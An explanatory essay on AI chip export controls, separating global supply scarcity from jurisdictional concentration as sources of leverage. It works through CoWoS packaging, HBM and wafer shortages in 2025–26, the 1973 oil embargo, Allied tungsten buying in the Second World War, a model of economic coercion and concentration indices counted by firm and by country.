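# Global Supply Scarcity and Jurisdictional Concentration as Sources of Export Control Leverage

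## What export controls withhold, and the stages of an AI chip

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the sale of an item to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses, or allows the sale only under a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the machines that make them, out of China. Such a rule works only if the target country can't get the item somewhere else. Writers on AI chips tend to give two reasons why China can't. Either there isn't enough of the item to meet demand, or the firms that make it are under the jurisdiction of the United States and its allies. People often confuse these two reasons.

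In 2023 the bottleneck in world production of AI chips was CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), a kind of packaging that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, also does nearly all of this packaging. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts that the company had no problem making the processors but could not package as many as customers wanted. Two months later chairman Mark Liu said that TSMC could meet about 80 percent of customers' needs and that he expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half, according to Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*. In July 2026 Wei was still describing packaging capacity in much the same terms, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

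Packaging capacity in those years was both scarce and concentrated in one firm on one island, so few people had reason to ask whether a Chinese buyer went without because of the general shortage or because the law barred the sale.

The terms "choke point" and "bottleneck" are both used loosely. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argues that "choke point" has no clear definition, and cites two Stanford researchers who use it interchangeably with "leading position". Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is, and uses "bottleneck" both for markets that one supplier dominates and for the American power grid, where no supplier dominates and the problem is a long queue.

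### Five terms

A stage is one step in making a product. Its output is globally scarce when world demand exceeds world supply at the going price, so some buyers wait or go without. Similarly, every hardware shop in the state sells out of generators before a hurricane, and late buyers go without.

Jurisdictional concentration is the share of a stage's supply that one government or coalition can legally withhold. It can be high even when supply is plentiful. For example, a town council that licenses nine of the town's ten taxis can forbid nine-tenths of the rides, even when half the taxis are idle. The controlling coalition is the group of governments that can jointly forbid sales. They may have that power because the factory is in their territory, because one of their companies owns it, or because it uses their technology.

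Leverage is the loss that a coalition controlling an input can impose on a target by withholding it, after the target has used its alternatives. If a council controls nine of a town's ten taxis and bars one resident from them, that person loses only the trips that the tenth taxi, a bicycle and a neighbour's car can't cover.

A bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits total output at a given time. A bakery with enough flour for a thousand loaves but oven capacity for only two hundred can bake only two hundred.

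A chokepoint is a stage where one government or coalition can cut off a chosen target while still supplying others, and the target has no adequate substitute in the near term. The definition is limited to the near term because substitutes do turn up. The Stimson Center piece reports that managers at chip companies doubt any chokepoint lasts long, since there is usually more than one way to get the same result.

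A second oven ends the bakery's bottleneck. It does nothing about the guard on the bridge.

### From the scanner to the finished chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the huge amount of arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of them and outsource the manufacturing. Their engineers use specialised design software. American companies held 96 percent of the market for this software in about 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

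Manufacturing starts with tools such as lithography scanners, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV scanners. Each is about the size of a bus and costs $150 million, according to the older figure that Lin quotes. ASML also dominates the market for deep ultraviolet immersion scanners, of which the Japanese firm Nikon holds 9 percent. These scanners are less precise, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC reportedly used deep ultraviolet equipment to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones.

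A chip factory needs many machines besides the scanner. Some lay thin films on the wafer, some coat it with light-sensitive resist, and others etch the pattern into the surface. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in most film-laying tools, Japan's Tokyo Electron and Screen supply nearly all the resist-processing tools, and the two countries share the etching market. Judging by these market shares, neither the United States, Japan, nor the Netherlands could equip a leading-edge factory alone, so a control on tools needs cooperation between countries. The Netherlands and Japan have put their own controls on EUV scanners and some immersion scanners.

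The chip factory, or fab, then repeats the cycle of film, pattern and etch for each layer until the wafer carries a grid of processor dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at roughly 90 percent. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic (processor) fabrication at 92 percent. The company's share and Taiwan's can diverge because TSMC can build fabs elsewhere, and by 2023 it was already building one in Arizona.

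Memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly so that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it. The HBM market is less concentrated than packaging by the usual measures of market share, but the difference matters little for an export control because all three firms are based in the United States or an allied country.

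Packaging brings the parts together. In its CoWoS process, TSMC sets the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, then mounts the assembly on a base. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this kind of packaging at 90 percent in 2025. ASE and Amkor, two contract packagers (known as OSATs), offered comparable processes in 2023, and Intel has a rival technology called EMIB.

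Industry analysts whom Shilov cites say contract packagers had taken so little of the work because of the risk. A packager that spoils an ordinary processor loses one chip, but one that spoils a package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks loses hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of parts, on work that earns it a thin margin. This reason for TSMC's dominance is commercial, not legal, and higher prices or larger orders could weaken it. By mid-2026 the contract packagers were expanding.

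The finished accelerator then goes into a server. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of the market. In Epoch AI's model, the fab makes the processor die about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before.

An accelerator needs every one of these parts, so the scarcest limits how many can be made. In a hypothetical week, fabs make enough dies for 100 accelerators, memory makers supply enough stacks for 70, and packaging lines have room for 60. Only 60 accelerators can ship, and another fab would only increase the number of dies waiting to be packaged that week.

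Something like this happened in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. It infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production. The inference is strong for packaging, because Epoch AI divides the four companies' use by an estimate of total capacity, so a share above 90 percent leaves little capacity idle. It is weaker for memory, because Epoch AI divides by the size of the HBM market in dollars, and the four companies would account for most sales even if memory makers had capacity to spare. The 12 percent share suggests that chip designers could have bid processor capacity away from phone makers, but had no comparable option in packaging or memory.

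That slack has since shrunk. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced processor lines, as well as its packaging lines, were short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same three years, the firms and countries behind each stage barely changed.

### What the United States restricts, and to what end

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In 2024 it added HBM and 24 types of manufacturing equipment (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The second Trump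 administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, and in January 2026 it opened the way for some sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. But since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for chips bound for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

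A government can use an export control to deny the target a technology, or use the threat of denial to get something else. The December 2024 package was meant to deny. BIS said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and impair China's effort to build its own chip industry. In May 2025, BIS told makers of chip design software that they would need licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China had agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The control lasted only about five weeks, so it failed to keep design software out of China. It seems to have worked as a bargaining move, though China had made its own threat with the magnets and also got something in return. A policy of denial has to last as long as the gap in capability matters, while a control used for bargaining is useful only if the government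 is willing to lift it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials object to mixing the two, because trading security decisions for commercial concessions departs from past American practice.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships for use in the United States. BIS can impose these terms only because it has jurisdiction over the chips, but the terms address scarcity, since they assume that a chip sold to China may be one that an American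 customer doesn't get.

### Short or plentiful, concentrated or dispersed

Supply at a given stage can be scarce or plentiful, and it can lie within one coalition's legal reach or outside anyone's. All four combinations occur among the stages of an AI chip.

| | One government or coalition can withhold most of the supply | No government or coalition can |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | CoWoS packaging | Grid power for new data centres |
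| **Plentiful** | Gallium | Quartz |

The evidence for the grid entry comes from the United States, and other countries' grids may have more room. A typical new American power plant now waits about five years for permission to connect, up from under two years in 2008, and Akimitsu counts roughly 2,600 gigawatts of capacity waiting in that queue. But countries generate most of their own electricity, so a foreign coalition could withhold very little of it.

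Chipmakers need small amounts of gallium, a metal that occurs in trace quantities in aluminium ores almost everywhere. Refiners recover it as a by-product, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply.

Quartz, the raw material for silicon, is one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Only unprocessed quartz belongs in the bottom right corner. At the next stage, smelters turn it into silicon metal, and China produces 87 percent of the world's output.

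## How a global shortage decides who goes without

Suppose a memory maker can build 60 HBM stacks this month, and three customers want 30 each: a cloud company, a carmaker in an allied country, and a state-backed laboratory in a country that an export control might later target. No control exists yet, so the maker may sell to all three, but it is 30 stacks short of filling their orders.

The maker could raise its price until a buyer drops out. That would probably be the carmaker, which has the thinnest margins, while the laboratory can keep bidding for as long as its government will pay. The maker could also sell next year's output now to whoever puts down a deposit, which favours buyers with spare cash and a firm plan. It could hold the price steady and set each customer's share itself. Suppliers that do this tend to put their biggest customers first, so the cloud company might get its full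 30 and the other two 15 each. Or it could fill orders in the order they were placed, in which case the laboratory only needs to have ordered early.

The laboratory may well go short under some of these methods because it is poor, small or late, but not because of its nationality. A government with money and a plan can fix most of those problems. A supplier could favour customers from friendly countries, or its government could push it to do so, but that would be political pressure and wouldn't require a shortage.

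### Rationing memory in 2026

The memory makers have recently used all of these methods at once. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 some memory chips cost ten times what they had a year earlier. Industry sources cited in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) estimate that the price of HBM could more than double in 2027.

High prices push buyers out. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices to fall by 10 to 15 percent in 2026. But they estimated that a 10 percent fall would free memory equal to only about 3 percent of world demand for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, which is stacked to make HBM.

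Memory suppliers often want a deposit of 25 to 30 percent of the purchase cost, on contracts of up to five years, and Micron holds $12.75 billion of its customers' money, as Faisal reports. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. For the big memory makers generally, Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, puts the share as high as 70 percent. These contracts settle who gets supply for several years, so a new buyer in 2028 can bid only for the remaining capacity, even if it has plenty of money.

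Memory makers had already allocated much of their 2027 output by early August 2026, Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. A Chinese account of the same news, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* by 鲍 (Bao), adds that buyers typically got 60 to 70 percent of what they had sought. Cloud and AI companies got priority, and phone and PC makers can expect less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Some firms didn't know that they needed to ask in July and August. Those that did kept quiet, an industry source said, because they feared that more buyers would mean smaller allocations.

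Many of the companies that go without are ones no Western government would want to hurt. Framework, an American maker of repairable computers, said suppliers had pulled out of agreements with it, and it had to cut the memory in PCs that customers had already ordered. Wealthy companies can also run short. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes how Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, HBM and even the special glass fibre that goes into circuit boards. Google could afford the parts it needed, but it was behind Nvidia in the queue and secured some critical ones too late, which held back its growth.

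TSMC's Wei said in April 2026 that when capacity is tight, "we do not pick and choose or play favorites among our customers," according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Chiam and colleagues describe the company as a kingmaker, and think it gave AI customers clear priority over phone makers in 2026 because AI chips are bigger, need more complex packaging and so bring in more money. TSMC doesn't publish how it allocates capacity, so it's hard to say which account is nearer the truth, but in both the company decides on commercial grounds.

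### Five times the packaging capacity in two years

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either, so the usual figures are analysts' estimates in wafers per month, where a wafer is a 12-inch disc that holds a batch of packages. Estimates that Epoch AI collected suggest that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years. It was about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

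In June 2025, the Taiwanese trade publisher DIGITIMES judged a packaging shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely. It expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and global capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging to grow by 48 percent, to 1.313 million wafers over the year. Other packagers, including the Chinese firm SJ Semiconductor, were also expanding. DIGITIMES also expected American export restrictions to sharply reduce the number of accelerators going to China, leaving more packaging capacity for everyone else.

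The forecast underestimated supply. A year later, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited an estimate that TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that contract packagers could add another 50,000 to 60,000.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
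| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026, forecast by DIGITIMES in June 2025 | 88,000 |
| 2026, range used by Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 |
| 2026, estimate relayed by TrendForce in June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |

If the newest estimate is right, TSMC will have built 35 to 60 percent more capacity than DIGITIMES expected. Its customers still want more, so the forecast must have been wrong mainly because it underestimated demand. Predictions of when a shortage will end could be wrong for the same reason. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) already reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, though the equipment for new lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

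The packaging shortage has eased but not ended. According to TrendForce, institutional investors forecast in June 2026 that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of the year. In July Wei called capacity "extremely tight", but Wei was responding to talk of competition from Intel's packaging and had a reason to emphasize strong demand for TSMC's.

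TSMC's vice president for packaging, Jun He, sounded more relaxed in August, saying the company hadn't fully met demand but was "getting very close", according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). In September Chen still found CoWoS in short supply. In late October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, which TSMC has not confirmed, that the company might raise its packaging prices by as much as 20 percent. These accounts are broadly consistent, since a supplier that could fill nine orders in ten would be close to meeting demand but would still leave some customers with nothing.

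### How Epoch AI worked out who used what

Epoch AI gets its figures for the four big chip designers' share of packaging, memory and logic wafers by dividing one estimate by another.

Epoch AI first estimates how much silicon, packaging and memory the designers used. It works out how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold, and shifts those numbers back in time to when the parts went into the chips. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds finished but unsold chips. It then multiplies the number of chips of each type by the amount of each input that one chip needs, allowing for chips that fail.

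The second estimate is of world supply. For logic wafers, Epoch AI starts from TSMC's revenue, which included about $8 billion from wafers made on its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed $20,000 a wafer, that is 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90 percent of the market, the world made about 445,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, separately put TSMC's output that quarter at about 385,000. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between the year-end capacity figures. It bases its HBM figure on Micron's statements that the world market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Outsiders don't know most of these inputs exactly, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reports the median.

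A fuller version of the same work gives slightly different shares for 2025: about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced logic. Its quarterly figures show that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. After that, TSMC's new lines opened and the share fell to between 83 and 86 percent. The designers' share of HBM rose from between 64 and 68 percent during 2024 to 97 percent at the end of 2025. So packaging seems to have been the tightest stage at the start of 2025 and memory at the end.

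Some of the 14 to 17 percent of packaging that the four designers didn't use was probably used by companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, and some may be an error in the estimates. The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual ones, because a timing error of a few weeks moves chips from one quarter to the next.

### Three-nanometre wafers and memory run short

In 2026, AI chip designers used up most of the spare capacity in logic wafers. Until then, most of the output from the generation of TSMC's manufacturing process called "three-nanometre" went into phones and PCs. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips onto it. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 percent of three-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They already considered these wafers a tighter limit than packaging.

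Phone makers still had chip capacity to give up. By one estimate, if TSMC moved 5 percent of the phone industry's three-nanometre wafers to AI, Nvidia could make about 100,000 more Rubin processors. At 25 percent, it could make about 700,000 more. But each extra processor would also need memory and packaging.

TSMC can't add wafers quickly because it must first build more clean rooms. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build, then more time to reach full output. TSMC was also slow to start. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. The company now plans new three-nanometre fabs in Tainan for the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, one in Arizona for the third quarter of 2027 and one in Japan for 2028, according to 张 (Zhang), in *台积电法说会*. Meanwhile, it is converting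 older five-nanometre tools. In October 2026, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded (reported in 郑 (Zheng, 2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

A shortage of wafers can hide a shortage of packaging capacity. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to have, since any extra lines would have no dies to package. Some of the apparent easing in packaging may therefore reflect a shortage of dies.

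The shortage has also spread up the supply chain. In June, Wei said that TSMC couldn't get enough chipmaking equipment, and that the equipment makers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By July, chip factories using older processes were raising their prices too (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*). Jun He expects supplies of memory, and of the boards that chip packages sit on, to be tight for the next few years.

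Memory is especially hard to supply because a gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the newest generation takes nearly four times as much. AI chips also need more HBM than they used to. Nvidia's H100 carried 80 gigabytes, and its B300 carries 288. As memory makers switched wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM ran short and its price rose sharply, until it was about as profitable as the HBM they had already contracted to sell. They then had little reason to switch more. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more than the contracted price to get extra HBM.

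TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues instead that certification as an Nvidia HBM supplier has replaced capacity as the real constraint in 2026. Certification matters a great deal to the memory makers, and a delay could keep Nvidia from buying usable memory. But moving Nvidia's orders from SK Hynix to Samsung doesn't increase the world's supply, so certification better explains which seller profits than why buyers go short.

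SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last through 2030, though it would benefit if customers believed this. Investors seem less sure. In late October, the company's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak, as Ganglani reports, amid fears that AI spending would slow. If it does, the shortage could end without any new factories.

### Chips for China in the tightest months

Shortage alone did not keep AI chips from China, even in the winter of 2024–25, when by Epoch AI's estimate the four designers were using practically all of the world's CoWoS capacity. Nvidia was then selling China the H20, a weaker processor that it had designed to fit within American export rules. It sold about 350,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and about 350,000 more in the first quarter of 2025. It had another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold when the US government restricted the chip in April 2025, and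 Epoch AI thinks Nvidia had finished most of those since January.

Each of those chips took up space on a packaging line while other customers were waiting, but Nvidia evidently considered them worth making. Export controls limited Chinese buyers to H20s instead of H100s, and later cut off the H20s too. The shortage had stopped neither the orders nor the production.

Something similar happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stocked up before American controls took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks that month alone. In Epoch AI's figures, buyers other than the four big designers accounted for 36 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion. Their share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter, when the controls were in force.

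This evidence is a little weaker than the H20 case. The stacks were probably of an older type, so Chinese buyers may not have been competing with Nvidia for the same product. The 36 percent is also what remained after Epoch AI subtracted the four designers' share, and Nvidia's growing demand would have shrunk it somewhat anyway. Still, China was able to buy in bulk in a tight market until the day the legal ban took effect.

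Nvidia later got around the packaging queue again. When it learned that the United States would license sales of its H200 chip to China, it turned to the contract packager Amkor to package the chips, according to Chiam and colleagues. American customers came ahead of Chinese ones only when a legal rule, the American terms of January 2026, required it.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria, the Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States, and soon to the Netherlands, because both had supported Israel. At the same time, they made oil scarce for all countries, not just those two, by cutting production. At first they cut it by at least 5 percent a month, and in November they lowered it to about a quarter below September's level.

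The embargo didn't work very well because, although the producers controlled their own wells, the big international oil companies decided where most of the cargoes went. The companies sent Arab oil to countries that could still receive it, and sent Iranian, Nigerian and other non-Arab oil to the United States and the Netherlands. They tried to spread the loss evenly, and embargoed countries ended up not much worse off than the rest.

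The production cut left the non-communist world with roughly 9 percent less oil in December than in October. By January 1974 the official price of Saudi crude was almost four times its level at the start of October. American drivers queued for hours at petrol stations, partly because federal controls kept the price of petrol too low to bring demand down to the available supply.

Countries friendly to the producers suffered too. The producers had promised Britain its usual supplies, but when the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked the heads of BP and Shell to deliver them, both refused to favour Britain over their other customers, even though its government owned about half of BP. India's oil bill soared even though its government sided with the Arab states.

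The cut won the producers some political influence. In November the European Community and then Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position, and the producers excused them from some further cuts. The producers were trying to make a general shortage selective after it had begun. But an exemption couldn't protect a country from the world price, and the companies were still distributing the cargoes.

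### Buying up Iberian tungsten

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States wanted to deny Germany tungsten, a material over which they had very little authority. Germany needed it for cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. Before the war it had bought most of its ore from China, but its invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 closed the last overland route from Asia. That left neutral Portugal and Spain as its main suppliers.

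The Allies couldn't forbid these sales. A British company owned Portugal's largest tungsten mine, but Germans owned others, and in Spain the ore went to whoever paid for it. The Allied navies could stop ships but not trains crossing into occupied France. So to keep the ore out of German hands, Britain, and from 1942 the United States, bought far more of it than they needed.

The Allies deliberately created a shortage by buying up tungsten. The price rose many times over, so villagers across northern Portugal and western Spain started digging for it, and the Allies had to buy the extra output as well. Germany still got some tungsten. In Portugal, the government fixed prices and divided the ore between the two sides, so Allied money counted for less there. In Spain, Germany ran short of pesetas in 1943, but then the Spanish government began repaying its Civil War debts, which gave the Germans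 money to bid with again.

Buying up a supply denies it to an enemy only while the enemy can't find more money, and the Allies had to keep paying for as long as the mines produced. In January 1944 the United States tried a different approach and stopped oil shipments to Spain, which depended on the Allies for almost all its oil. By May Spain had agreed to cut its tungsten exports to Germany to a few dozen tons a month. In June Portugal, also under Allied pressure, stopped its own tungsten exports to Germany altogether.

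## How allied jurisdiction denies a supply

Spain gave way over tungsten in 1944 because it couldn't replace Allied oil. The next year the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which explains why threats to cut off trade work. Countries trade because both gain, but one may gain much more than the other or find the trade much harder to replace. The country that can more easily do without the trade has power over the other.

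Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 percent of Germany's imports. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered much. Hirschman thought this power depended on how much the weaker partner gained from the trade and how long and painful it would be to adjust to its loss, neither of which requires a shortage.

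### What a target loses by refusing

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this idea in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A powerful country supplies inputs to foreign firms and threatens to cut those firms off unless they do something costly, such as giving up a rival's equipment. A firm that agrees bears the cost but keeps all its inputs (its "inside option"), while a firm that refuses loses the powerful country's inputs and makes do with whatever else it can find (its "outside option"). The powerful country can demand at most the difference between what the firm can earn with its inputs and without them.

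The powerful country can widen the gap between its inputs and the alternatives by making its own cheap and good, so that foreigners come to rely on them, or by making the alternatives worse. A government that expects threats will narrow the gap by subsidising alternatives at home, even if they are inferior.

The United States often withholds AI chips from China without asking for anything, which immediately leaves Chinese firms with their outside option. The gap between that option and access to the chips is China's loss, which is the coalition's leverage.

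To estimate the gap from trade data, Clayton and colleagues assume a "constant elasticity of substitution". When one input becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, firms shift their relative purchases by a fixed percentage, called the elasticity. A high elasticity means that firms can swap the inputs easily. In slightly simplified notation, the coalition's power over a country is then:

Power = β/(1 − β) × the sum, over sectors, of S × 1/(1 − η) × ln[1 − F + F × (1 − ω)^((η − 1)/(σ − 1))]

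- β is the return to scale. A firm that doubles all its inputs gets 2^β times the output. Clayton and colleagues use 0.8, which makes the first fraction 4.
- S is the share of the country's input spending that goes to a sector.
- F is the share of the sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers.
- ω is the share of that foreign spending that the coalition controls.
- σ is the elasticity between one foreign country's products and another's.
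- η is the elasticity between foreign and home-made products.

The result is roughly the fraction of profits that the country's producers would lose, so 0.1 means about 10 percent. It assumes producers have had time to look for new suppliers, so it doesn't measure the disruption of the first few weeks.

Clayton and colleagues apply the formula to two broad sectors, finance and everything else, with data from 2019. They find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufactured goods. Their main estimates group AI chips with cars and furniture, so they can't be used to measure how much leverage the chip controls give. The formula also assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices. China buys so many chips that it would push up the price of whatever supply was left, so the formula would probably understate its loss. It counts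 only profits, but the American government cares mostly about military uses of AI, which may be worth little to any company.

### Why the last few percent matter so much

Suppose a country uses 100 memory stacks a month and a coalition supplies 80 of them. If the coalition stops, the other suppliers have to raise their output from 20 stacks a month to 100, five times their old output. If the coalition supplied 90, they have to grow tenfold, and if it supplied 95, twentyfold. In general, they have to multiply their output by 1/(1 − ω), where ω is the coalition's share of the supply.

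The same expression appears in the model, where the coalition's withdrawal raises the effective price of foreign supplies by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). The table shows this factor for the two elasticities that Clayton and colleagues use, 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace.

| Coalition's share of foreign supply | Growth needed from other suppliers | Price rise if σ = 6 | Price rise if σ = 1.78 |
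|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.8 times | 47 times |

HBM is probably closer to the last column than to the one before it, since an AI accelerator designed around HBM can't simply use another type of memory. But nobody seems to have a good estimate.

If η is 1, the coalition's power rises by the same amount every time the supply outside its control halves. Increasing its market share from 90 to 95 percent therefore adds as much power as increasing it from zero to 50 percent.

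Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure if it has an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market. They give the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western countries sanctioned it over Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the much harsher financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

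Uncontrolled suppliers that make 10 percent of the world's output can meet the needs of a target that uses only 5 percent, because the target can outbid their other customers, who can then buy from the coalition instead. Oil companies rerouted supplies in a similar way in 1973. This works less well when the target is as big as China, or when the coalition's factories are at full capacity and can't supply the displaced customers.

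A coalition can control all of the world's exports of a good and still have little leverage over a large country with its own industry. If that country makes 70 percent of the good itself and can readily substitute its own output for imports (an η above 1), its loss from a cutoff has a ceiling.

### Counting firms and counting governments

Hirschman also devised an index of how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Competition authorities now apply a version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), to firms. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, so a market with one seller scores 10,000 and one with four equal sellers scores 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

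Akimitsu calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain.

| Stage | HHI | Counts | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Firms | 63% (top three) |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | Firms | 74% (top three) |
| HBM | 4,174 | Firms | 57% |
| CoWoS packaging | 8,100 | Firms | 90% |
| EUV scanners | About 10,000 | Firms | 100% |
| Silicon metal | 7,590 | Countries | 87% |
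| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | Countries | 90% |
| Gallium | 9,804 | Countries | 99% |

Packaging and rare-earth processing have the same score, but the 90 percent is one company's share in packaging and one country's share in rare earths. The rare-earth score would be the same even if dozens of competing refiners in that country split the work. Only the country's share shows how much a government could withhold.

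The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much more concentrated when measured by country than by firm. The largest maker has about 57 percent of the market, and a concentration index of 4,174 implies that the other two have around 21.5 percent each. Counting by country gives South Korea's two makers about 78.5 percent and the United States 21.5, which raises the index to about 6,600. Counting the two governments as one coalition raises it to 10,000, the maximum. The three firms compete fiercely for Nvidia's orders, but a Chinese buyer can't benefit from that competition if both governments forbid the sale.

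Design software has an even lower concentration score than HBM and barely counts as highly concentrated. But nearly all of it is American, so one government could withhold it.

A high concentration score for countries doesn't guarantee leverage. Akimitsu finds that the makers of leading AI models score about 490 when counted by firm and 5,539 when counted by country, because nearly all of them are in the United States or China. Neither country can cut the other off from AI models, since each makes its own. To find the jurisdictional concentration of a stage, we need to add up the shares of the suppliers that a coalition can command and check that the target isn't a big producer itself.

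### How American law applies to a factory abroad

The simplest way for a government to control a sale is to control the border the goods cross. ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, so it needs a Dutch licence to ship the restricted models. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that Taiwanese firms need permission to supply. But the United States wants to control many goods that never enter its territory, and it has a few ways to do so.

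Jurisdiction can restrict people. The US rules of October 2022 barred American citizens and residents, wherever they worked, from helping advanced chip factories in China. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers within days.

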